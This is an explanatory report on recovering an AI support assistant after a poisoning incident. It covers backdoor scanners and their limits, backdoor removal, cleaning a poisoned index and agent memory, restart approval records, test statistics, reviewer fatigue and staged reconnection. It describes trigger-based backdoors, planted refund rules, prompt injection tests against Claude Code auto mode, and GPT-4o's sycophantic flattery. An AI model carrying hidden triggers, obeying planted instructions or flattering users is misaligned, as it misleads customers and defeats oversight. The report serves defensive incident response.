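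### What tests can establish about hidden backdoors

Asking the assistant simple questions about refunds, worded in many different ways, is a better test for the false refund rule than scanning Thursday's adapter, so a clean scan isn't enough reason to keep the adapter. The rule has no trigger, so the assistant may repeat it to anyone who asks about refunds. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that methods which reconstruct a trigger cannot work on poisoning that doesn't use one.

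A hidden backdoor is harder to find because staff don't know which input triggers it. Researchers mostly test their detectors on models that they or other researchers have poisoned. As of August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of a released model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without knowing the trigger or its effect in advance. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then picks out possible trigger phrases, tests them and produces a ranked list of likely triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable.

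Tanveer's scanner looks for unusual internal activity when the model processes rare or special tokens, and for outputs that request a harmful action, such as starting a program. It labels each file as backdoored, suspicious or clean.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, rank prompts for human review rather than judging whether a model has a hidden behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trained model learns the ordinary behaviour but not any hidden behaviour that those prompts never trigger. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten test prompts and rank the groups by how much the models differ, with the largest differences first.

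| Method | Poisoned models found | False alarms | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models | The team has the weights, and the trigger produces a fixed response |
| Tanveer's scanner | 4 of 5 | It called all 17 clean models suspicious, but none backdoored | The scanner can provoke and recognise the harmful output |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' ranking | No verdict | No verdict | A clean public model exists, and some test prompts come close to the trigger |

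The figures Matsuoka reports for Microsoft's scanner are the most encouraging of these, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of correctly passing all 13. On a harder task, in which the trigger made models write varying kinds of insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights. A company that rents its model over the internet can't use the scanner, because it doesn't have the model's weights.

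A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind the scanner was tested on. If the scanner catches 88% of these and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. The same result is much weaker evidence against other kinds of backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

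Tanveer's results are harder to use. He refined the scanner's rules on the same 22 files he tested it on, so it may do worse on new ones. The scanner rated no file as clean, and 17 of the 18 it called suspicious were in fact clean. In a separate test, he compared models' weights with those of a trusted copy. This flagged two backdoored models, but also a harmless fine-tuned one. A company that fine-tunes every night could expect many false alarms like this.

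The ranking by Haselhorst and colleagues did better than chance. They scored each list from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter, one version of the method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of the "sleeper agent" setup, in which a fixed tag makes the model write a hateful sentence, it scored 0.40 against 0.17. The researchers included some prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That seems fair for Harry Potter, but a company might have no prompts that resemble an arbitrary string of characters.

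These tools are more useful for showing that a model is compromised than for showing that it is safe. If a scanner finds a trigger, staff can enter it and see how the model responds. If the scanner finds nothing, staff should still use the model's history to decide whether to trust it, and Thursday's adapter remains suspect.

### Removing a backdoor from the weights

If staff find a trigger in a model that they can't replace, they can train the model to ignore it, but that may not be enough. Microsoft found that parts of a trigger, sometimes a single token, can also activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports harmful responses even to words different from the original trigger. Tests of a repair should therefore include variations of the trigger and unrelated words.

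There may also be a second backdoor that nobody has found. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one backdoor would weaken others. They gave six models from three families up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German. Others changed its sentiment, put it in upper or lower case, or made the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

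The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. In 1% of the samples, the trigger appeared but the text continued normally. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor or the ones that changed letter case also suppressed the French backdoor, but removing "Bob" hardly affected it. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the most persistent in all the models and largely survived the removal of other kinds.

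Bouger and colleagues also trained a control model for the same number of steps on about 20,000 samples of clean text without triggers, and the backdoors stayed as strong as before. Clean data did weaken the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, but much more slowly in continued pretraining than in fine-tuning, and Bouger and colleagues' training was closer to continued pretraining. A company shouldn't count on a few more nights of ordinary training to clean a model. Matsuoka also advises against relying on fine-tuning to do this, although he cites a more specialised method that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

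Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant harmless backdoors and later remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoors too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar method. The idea is appealing when the trigger is unknown, but the fixed sentences that resist removal are a serious limitation, since an attacker could choose one. Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed responses, so the two approaches might complement each other, though nobody seems to have tested them together.

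A narrower repair resets and retrains only some parts of the model. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) compares the weights of clean and poisoned models to select those parts, and focuses on the early layers. A company that has a clean copy for this comparison could often use that copy instead of repairing the poisoned one.

### Repairing the index and the memory

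Replacing the adapter doesn't remove the refund document from the index or any notes from agent memory, so the index and memory need their own repairs. Waiting for symptoms isn't safe, because poisoned documents can cause what Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe as silent corruption with a delayed trigger.

Staff can quarantine a single known document and delete its passages from the index. CoSAI has a sample playbook for a related attack, in which someone plants misleading tags on documents. Under that playbook, staff remove the item from the index, review and correct the tags by hand, and then recompute the numbers that represent the validated items.

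If staff don't know how many documents an attacker planted, they should rebuild the whole index. Restoring Monday's 10:00 index would bring back any document planted earlier. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding from records with a known origin instead of restoring the database as it was. For the support assistant, this means checking who uploaded each file in the file store and when, then indexing only the files that pass. A small team can concentrate on files from the suspect account and files that changed since the earliest suspect date.

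Memory is harder to rebuild because there may be no original to check against. An indexed file also exists outside the index, but an entry the model wrote, such as "this customer prefers email", may exist only in memory. Some systems also summarise old entries into new ones, so a planted claim can survive in a summary after staff delete the original entry. CoSAI's playbook for memory attacks has analysts compare suspect entries with earlier harmless ones, then delete or relabel the malicious entries.

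Staff can keep entries that predate the compromise and have a known origin, and quarantine everything else. If the records don't show where entries came from, a full reset may be the only safe option. The memory attack that Sunil and colleagues studied worked best on an empty memory, so it would make sense to put some reviewed entries back before customers return. This could help in some cases, but they didn't test it as a way to recover.

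### Keeping the contamination from coming back

Copies elsewhere can undo these repairs. For example, the support assistant might have a standby in another data centre with its own copy of the index. If staff clean only the main index, the software may well treat the removed passages as missing and restore them from the standby the next time the two copies synchronise.

The same thing can happen with agents' settings. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malicious software found in about 323 packages in May 2026. It added commands to the settings of programming agents and editors, so it ran again when a session started or someone opened a folder. It also searched the computer for other projects to copy itself into. Replacing the model or clearing its conversations would not have removed the malware.

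Several precautions reduce this risk:

- **Repair sources before copies.** The planted file has to leave the file store before anyone rebuilds the index.
- **Keep synchronisation off until every copy is clean.** When staff turn it on again, the repaired copy should overwrite the others at first, without accepting anything from them.
- **Mark contaminated backups.** Staff should keep them as evidence but prevent anyone from restoring them by mistake. In the example, this includes every index backup since the earliest planted document arrived.
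- **Keep a list of known bad content.** The refresh job can refuse files whose checksums are on the list. Changing one comma changes a file's checksum, so the job should compare the text as well.
- **Search again after each restore or synchronisation.** A planted passage that returns after a day usually means there is a copy somewhere that staff have missed.

Backups need protection from the system they're meant to repair. Matsuoka advises keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration, and not giving ordinary agents backup credentials. He also warns that an agent could ruin backups indirectly by changing how long the company keeps them.

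### Using incident data for later training

The quarantined conversations and documents would make useful training material because they contain real attacks, including some that the assistant failed to resist. CoSAI suggests using such material in later training. Until the investigation is over, though, it is primarily evidence, and staff may need it to determine when an earlier compromise happened. Deleting conversations that seem useless or correcting wrong answers would destroy that evidence.

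Even having an LLM read the material carries some risk. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations, and its suggested precautions include isolated environments. If an attacker planted a document instructing the support assistant to hide something, the investigators' assistant could follow the same instruction.

CoSAI doesn't set out how to turn this material into training data. A cautious company could release it in steps:

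1. **Seal the originals.** Staff keep a record of who has had access, and any later work uses a copy.
2. **Wait for a release decision.** A named investigator confirms that the team understands the attack, and legal staff confirm that the company may use the data for training.
3. **Label each item.** The label gives the incident and describes the item, for instance as an attack, a contaminated answer or an ordinary conversation from the same period. Unclear items stay in quarantine.
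4. **Supply the right behaviour.** Reviewers pair the question about refunds with the correct rule. In training on people's preferences, the contaminated answer can appear as the worse of two options. They remove customers' personal details and any passwords or keys.
5. **Set some attacks aside for testing.** If the model trains on all of them, a good test score may only show that it has memorised them.
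6. **Have a second person approve the finished set.** The training job should accept only data with a valid release label, so that a file whose label goes missing stays out.
7. **Record which models use it.** If a reviewer mislabelled a batch, the company can then find and withdraw every adapter that learned from it.

Labeling a false refund answer as an attack won't stop the model from learning it if reviewers leave it as the answer to imitate.

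## Manual review before restart

By the following Tuesday, the staff who run the support assistant have quarantined the refund document, rebuilt the index and restored the last adapter from before the document arrived. They think the assistant can answer refund questions again. Somebody now has to check that with evidence that doesn't depend on their confidence.

CoSAI lists "required approvals" among its recovery steps, along with verification criteria and a phased plan for restoring service. It also asks companies to get leadership approval at key recovery stages, but it doesn't specify which stages or what the approver should review, so each company has to decide both.

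### What the reviewer has to establish

A reviewer needs evidence on six points before approving a restart:

1. **The team knows the cause, or knows the limits of its uncertainty.** Staff may never learn how an outsider got a password. They can still go ahead if they know the earliest time he could have used it and have treated everything since then as suspect. If they can't put a date on it, they don't know which versions to trust.
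2. **The repair deals with that cause.** Deleting the refund document isn't enough if the same person can upload another one tomorrow.
3. **The original failure no longer happens.** CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before the system returns to service. For the support assistant, staff could put a copy of the refund document through the normal upload process on an isolated test system and see whether it still reaches an answer.
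4. **Each part has only the permissions it needs.** Emergency work tends to add permissions, such as a temporary administrator account that nobody remembers to close. The reviewer should ask for a reason for every permission, including the old ones.
5. **Monitoring would catch a repeat.** The best evidence is an alert that somebody has set off on purpose since the repair.
6. **The team has rehearsed a way back.** DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a survey report from a Google research programme on how companies build and run software, calls untested recovery plans useless. Only 40% of its respondents tested recovery on their live systems at least once a year.

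If one check fails, the reviewer can sometimes approve a partial restart. For example, if the alert for suspicious emails doesn't work, the email connector can stay off while the assistant answers questions.

### A completed approval record

This record covers the simpler version of the case, in which the outsider planted only the refund document. The details are invented. "Monday" means the day the document arrived.

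| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Let the assistant answer refund questions again, for a small share of customers at first |
| Versions covered | Adapter from Monday, 02:00, and index rebuilt on Saturday, both identified by checksum |
| Still paused | Nightly training, automatic promotion, hourly refresh, email connector |
| Cause | An outsider used an employee's account to upload the document. The first unfamiliar login was on Monday at 09:40 |
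| Remaining uncertainty | Nobody knows how he got the password. Login records go back 90 days and show no earlier unfamiliar login |
| Repair | Staff locked the account, quarantined its uploads since 09:40 on Monday and rebuilt the index from checked files. A second employee now approves each upload |
| Original failure | 300 differently worded refund questions: no false answers from the repaired version, 41 from Thursday's version |
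| Permissions | The assistant can read the current customer's orders and change nothing. Staff have closed Thursday's temporary administrator account |
| Monitoring | A test answer with the false rule set off an alert within four minutes |
| Way back | On Sunday, staff practised taking over refund questions. It took 12 minutes |
| Reviewer's doubts | Some answers about late refunds seemed abrupt. The reviewer read 50 more and found no errors of fact |
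| Decision | Approved for this request only. The approval lapses if any listed version or permission changes |
| Names | Prepared by the engineer who made the repair; reviewed by an engineer from another team; pause lifted by the incident commander |

The test results and logs go in an attached folder, which keeps the record to one page. The row on remaining uncertainty may matter most later, because if somebody finds a second planted document, the company can use it to see which assumption was wrong and which approvals relied on that assumption.

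The record specifies exact versions because an approval for "the support assistant" would also seem to cover the next adapter the pipeline produced. Each later step that restores more customers or permissions has its own decision.

### Who signs

The engineer who made the repair should prepare the record, because she knows the most about it, but she shouldn't review it alone. Her tests rely on the same understanding of the incident as her repair. If she believes that the outsider planted only a refund rule, she will remove the refund document and then ask the assistant about refunds, and she could miss a false warranty rule both times. A colleague may start from a different guess. The engineer has also been working on the problem since Thursday and probably wants it to be over, so she may approve the repair too quickly.

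Regulations often require a second person to approve changes. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes the usual rule, segregation of duties, under which someone other than the author approves each change so that nobody controls the whole process alone. If a small company has just one engineer who understands the pipeline, a less expert reviewer can still check that each row of the record has evidence and watch the engineer repeat a test.

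Leadership approval makes most sense at stages where the company is accepting a risk on other people's behalf. For the support assistant, those could be returning refund answers to all customers, reconnecting email and restarting nightly training. A senior manager can decide whether the company is willing to continue without knowing how the outsider got the password, but she can't usefully recheck 300 test answers.

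### What 300 clean tests show

If an assistant gives a wrong answer with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time. For 300 tests:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

For other numbers of clean tests, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

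Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. If the support assistant handles 200 refund questions a day, a 1% failure rate means two customers a day get a wrong answer. The company could accept that for a few days while staff read the refund conversations, but a 1% chance of showing a customer somebody else's order would be far too high.

The result also means little unless the tests can detect the fault, so staff put the same 300 questions to Thursday's version on an isolated system. If Thursday's version had also passed, the questions would have been too easy or too unlike the ones that trigger the fault.

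Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests of "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In this mode, an automated check replaces most requests for the user's permission. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But the average success rate was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the tests could hardly show what auto mode added.

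The 720 attempts weren't fully independent either. If they had been, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. If all ten attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, there would effectively be only 72 tests, and the bound would be about 4%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. For this reason, the support assistant's staff used 300 different wordings instead of asking 30 questions ten times each.

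Some of the questions should also be new to whoever made the repair. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode's check. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Anthropic reports that the check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Repairs can break things that used to work, so a reviewer should repeat some old tests along with the new ones.

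However many tests staff run, they won't reveal a backdoor unless one of them contains its trigger. The 1% bound applies to questions like the ones staff asked. A trigger made of three words from a list of 10,000 could be any of a trillion sequences, and 300 ordinary refund questions would almost certainly not include the right one. The poisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues trained seemed safe until a request contained its trigger. Scanners for hidden triggers also have limits (see the previous section), so the reviewer has to rely mainly on the version's history.

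Random tests can miss a weakness that an adaptive attacker would find, because he chooses his questions instead of asking typical ones. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets an injected instruction past the assistant's defences. A test of 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and he may then be able to use it every day. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs evaluation were tuned to an older Claude model that wasn't among the three tested, so the results may understate what an attacker could do by tuning attacks to the model in use.

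The reviewer should record a narrow claim, such as "fewer than about 1% of ordinary refund questions get the false rule, at 95% confidence". Tight permissions are more useful against a persistent attacker than another 300 tests, because they limit what a successful attack gains.

### How OpenAI approved the sycophantic GPT-4o

A reviewer can also have good test results but a vague sense that something is wrong. OpenAI was in this position in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Although no attacker was involved, the case is useful here because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the approval decision in unusual detail.

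OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its behavior, said it felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in its tone and style.

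OpenAI had to choose between the metrics and the testers' impressions, and it launched the model because users had responded positively. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

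OpenAI then said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. It would start treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI published these commitments a week after the update, so the post can't show how well the new process worked.

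This case is the reason the support assistant's record has a row for doubts. If a vague doubt could block a restart, the system might never return, because nobody can disprove a feeling. A workable rule is to require a fixed amount of extra checking for each doubt. The reviewer writes down what she noticed and reads another 50 answers, or asks a colleague to. If no problem turns up, the restart can go ahead with the doubt on record.

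### How well people review

All of this assumes that reviewers will notice what is wrong with a system. The largest recent test of that assumption involved a much quicker kind of review, in which Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

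Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

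Anthropic was defending its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but low stakes alone can't easily explain the drop over a session. Even after these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A restart review is probably more like approving a whole plan in Claude Code than approving individual prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Many of those rejections may reflect taste rather than safety, but people do seem to read a plan more closely than one of dozens of prompts in a day.

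Better evidence also helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions by an AI agent. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless, but it has copied the raw invoices into that file several steps earlier. The researchers gave four groups different amounts of information:

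| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

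Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The final step, which only reorganised those facts, may have made no difference, since its uncertainty range included zero. The study was small, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Half of the actions in the study were unsafe, far more than a reviewer would normally see. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

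The approval record for the support assistant follows the same idea, because a request to "restore adapter 0417" would give the reviewer almost no information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

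Reviewers may also become less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. The AI agents may have improved, though, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals.

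People do not always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice from an AI system significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. In another 29 cases, the AI's advice corrected their mistake.

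Much seems to depend on whether people have learned to trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists received mammogram ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct. When later ratings were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were 45.5% accurate, compared with 82.3% when the ratings were right. A reviewer who has seen ten good repairs from the same engineer may be just as trusting with the eleventh.

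A few habits may keep reviewers from simply agreeing with a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see a recommendation, give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and have somebody audit a sample of their agreements. Refusing should also be as easy as approving, because a form that requires a three-page explanation to refuse but only a signature to approve encourages approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

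### The case against more approvals

Many software engineers would object that approval procedures slow a company down without making its software safer. The best-known evidence is DORA's 2019 survey, in which respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be among the low performers at delivering software. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier.

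Data from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), give some support to this view. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Committees called change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms they rejected none all year. Major changes still caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

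Neither source shows that the approvals caused the failures. A company may set up a board because its releases keep failing, and major changes are harder than minor ones regardless of who approves them. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer incidents from changes. *The New Change Management*, by the market research firm Forrester, similarly reports that good change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not.

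But a restart after an incident isn't a routine change. With an ordinary update, the team can assume that the system was sound yesterday and that nobody is trying to break it. Neither assumption holds after the refund document. DORA's failure rate counts a change as a failure if it visibly degrades a service or needs a fix, so a backdoor that nobody has triggered would count as a success. Restarts are also rare, so reviewing them shouldn't create the queue of delayed releases that DORA blames for the harm.

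This reply justifies reviewing the restart, but not having a distant committee do it. DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, which is just as true after an incident. It prefers review by a colleague who knows the work, supported by automated tests. For that reason, the reviewer in the support assistant's record is an engineer from another team, and senior managers are involved at only a few points.

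DORA is also right that companies often respond to a failure by adding approval steps that they never remove, which it expects to make things worse. The special review should therefore have an end date. Once the assistant is fully back in service, minor changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in its greeting, don't need the incident commander's approval.

### When approval becomes a formality

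A reviewer who never refuses a request may just work with careful engineers, but 30 approvals in a row are worth checking. If one request in ten had a real gap in its evidence, a reviewer who always spotted the gap would approve 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. Most companies won't have 30 restarts to count, but they can include a faulty record in an exercise, perhaps one whose checksum belongs to a different adapter, and see whether the reviewer notices.

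Missing evidence is easier to spot. The signs include a record marked "tested" with no number, a rollback rehearsal marked "not applicable", or a signature added two minutes after the reviewer received 300 test answers. Approval on the condition that someone adds the missing test later has the same problem, unless the restart waits for that test.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a gap. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the repair is finished, the company should write down what it will accept, such as no false answers in 300 tests, so that the team can't lower the standard to fit the result. The paper also argues that sending a reviewer too many requests can make a system less safe, because a tired reviewer approves the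 dangerous one along with the rest. A restart review should cover the six points once, without requiring a separate signature for every file in the rebuilt index.

Deadlines can do the most damage because they often come from outside the response team. If the company has told customers that refund answers will return on Wednesday at 09:00, and the reviewer receives the record on Tuesday at 17:00, she can hardly refuse to sign it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make their errors larger when they did. The company can avoid this pressure by telling customers when they will hear more, and not setting a restart date until somebody has signed the record.

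## Reconnecting in stages

Under the signed approval record, the support assistant can answer refund questions for a small share of customers. Email, the hourly index refresh and nightly training are still off. If staff restored all of them in one afternoon and something went wrong, they wouldn't know which one had caused it. The assistant could also follow any planted instruction that the repair had missed and use the email connector again.

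A staged return restores the least dangerous functions first. A wrong answer on a test machine does no harm, but one given to a customer may require a refund, and an email sent in error cannot be taken back. Automated retraining returns last, because a fault in the training data can reappear long after it seems to be gone.

### The order of return

The thresholds in this table are choices for the support assistant, and another company might reasonably pick others.

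| Stage | Entry condition | What staff watch | Who decides | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | Staff have identified every restored part by its checksum | The original failure, and attempts to reach outside addresses | The engineer leading the repair | The failure happens again: back to repair |
| Copies of real requests | The isolated tests are clean, and dummy versions replace all tools | Differences from the answers customers actually received | The reviewer | A false refund rule or another customer's data: back to isolated tests |
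| Small share of users, read-only access | The reviewer and commander have signed the approval record | Refund conversations, complaints, and the model version behind each answer | The incident commander | One confirmed false refund answer: staff take over refunds |
| Write access with human approval | Staff have read 300 refund conversations and found no false rule, and the connector has a new credential | Actions that staff refuse, and why | The commander and the owner of the connected system | A proposed action that follows planted text: back to read-only |
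| Normal permissions | Staff have approved 300 actions without finding a serious error | The number and type of actions on each connector | A senior manager | An unauthorised action: staff revoke the connector's credential |
| Automated retraining | Two weeks at normal permissions without a serious fault, and screened training data | Each new adapter, compared with a fixed reference | A senior manager | A failed test: staff stop training and restore the last approved adapter |

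The isolated tests are the ones in the approval record. They run on a copy of the system that can't reach customers, the internet or the live databases.

In the next stage, engineers send the repaired version a copy of each real request and store its answer without showing it to anyone. The approval stays valid because none of the listed versions or permissions changes. Staff are still answering refund questions themselves, so they can compare their answers with the assistant's on all 200 or so questions a day. The assistant needs dummy tools, because with real ones it might carry out a copied request to send an email. The comparison works less well after the first exchange, because the customer's next message responds to what the employee wrote. Faults that develop over a long conversation may therefore appear only with real users.

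Engineers should pick the small share of customers at random and keep each customer on one version, so that staff can trace a complaint to the version that caused it. The index goes out of date while the hourly refresh is off, but an employee can approve batches of changed files by hand. Each batch changes the index's checksum, so the approval record must be updated too. The hourly refresh can resume with normal permissions.

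Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describe changes in August 2025 that made user confirmation a standard step before the company's AI agents cancel an order, reset a password, update a customer's contact details or take certain other actions. This was meant to reduce the risk from prompt injection. It helps if somebody else planted the instruction, but not if the user is the attacker, so an employee should approve the support assistant's actions during a staged return. It makes sense to begin with one kind of action, such as emails that confirm a refund. At 30 emails a day, the 300 approvals take ten working days, and someone has time to read each email.

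"Normal permissions" means what each connector needs now, which may be less than it had before the incident.

Retraining comes last partly because the evidence from the earlier stages applies only to the version tested. If the restored assistant handled 50 refund conversations a day while the pipeline promoted a new adapter every night, six days would produce 300 conversations but only 50 for each version. Repairing a fault also restarts the count, because it creates a new version.

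### What a small share of traffic can reveal

Suppose a larger service handles 20,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them, or 1,000, to the restored system. If a fault appears at random in 0.1% of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a day is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%

After two days the chance is about 86%. It reaches 95% after about 3,000 conversations, which takes three days.

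A larger share of traffic would reveal the fault sooner but affect more people before anyone could react. At 5% of traffic, the fault affects about one customer a day. At full traffic, it would almost certainly appear on the first day but affect about 20 customers. If staff need a day to notice a problem and switch the system back, the smaller share is clearly better.

Smaller companies can't copy the 5% figure. The support assistant receives about 200 refund questions a day, so 5% would be ten a day, and reaching 300 would take a month. With a quarter of the questions, it would reach 300 in six days. Even then, the company could only rule out a failure rate above about 1%. Checking for a 0.1% failure rate would take 3,000 conversations, or all its refund traffic for 15 days.

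The calculation assumes that somebody notices the fault whenever it appears. A customer who hears a plausible but false refund rule may believe it. If staff and monitors catch only one fault in five, the chance of finding it on the first day falls from 63% to 18%, and reaching 95% takes about 15 days instead of three. If nothing in the monitoring can detect the fault, more traffic won't help. The support assistant's staff therefore read the refund conversations instead of relying on complaints alone.

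It also assumes that each conversation has the same independent chance of showing the fault. That assumption fails for a hidden trigger, because an attacker can wait to use it until the company has restored every permission. OWASP lists the timing and sequence of inputs among common backdoor triggers. A backdoor that activates next January won't appear in three days of October traffic, however many conversations there are.

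Faults that affect only a few customers cause a similar problem. Suppose a fault appears only for 20 customers who write in a particular language. If engineers assign 5% of customers to the restored system, there is a 36% chance that the group includes none of the 20. Keeping the same group for another week doesn't change this, but choosing a new group gives engineers another chance to include an affected customer. Three days without problems are good evidence against common, visible faults, but not against rare ones.

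### New credentials for each connector

A connected system generally accepts anyone who presents a valid token, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Copying often leaves no trace, so staff may find no sign that the support assistant's email credential was copied even if it was. Reactivating the credential would also restore access for anyone who had a copy.

Replacing the credential is also a good time to narrow what it allows:

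1. Staff secure the place where the company stores its credentials. Otherwise an intruder who can still read it will get the new ones too.
2. They give each connector its own credential. If email and customer records shared one, staff couldn't revoke access to email without also cutting off order lookups.
3. They start with no permissions and add only what the connector needs. The email connector may send messages to the customer in the current conversation, but it has no reason to read the company's mailboxes.
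4. They limit how long each session lasts and which network addresses can use the credential.
5. They test the new credential with an action that it should allow and one that it shouldn't, then check that the connected system refuses the old one.

The connected system has to enforce these limits, because an injected instruction could override an instruction in the assistant's prompt not to read mailboxes.

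Staff also need to replace any secrets that the connector could read. Customers and employees sometimes put passwords in support messages, and a thief who has copied those messages can use the passwords without the connector.

### Salesloft Drift

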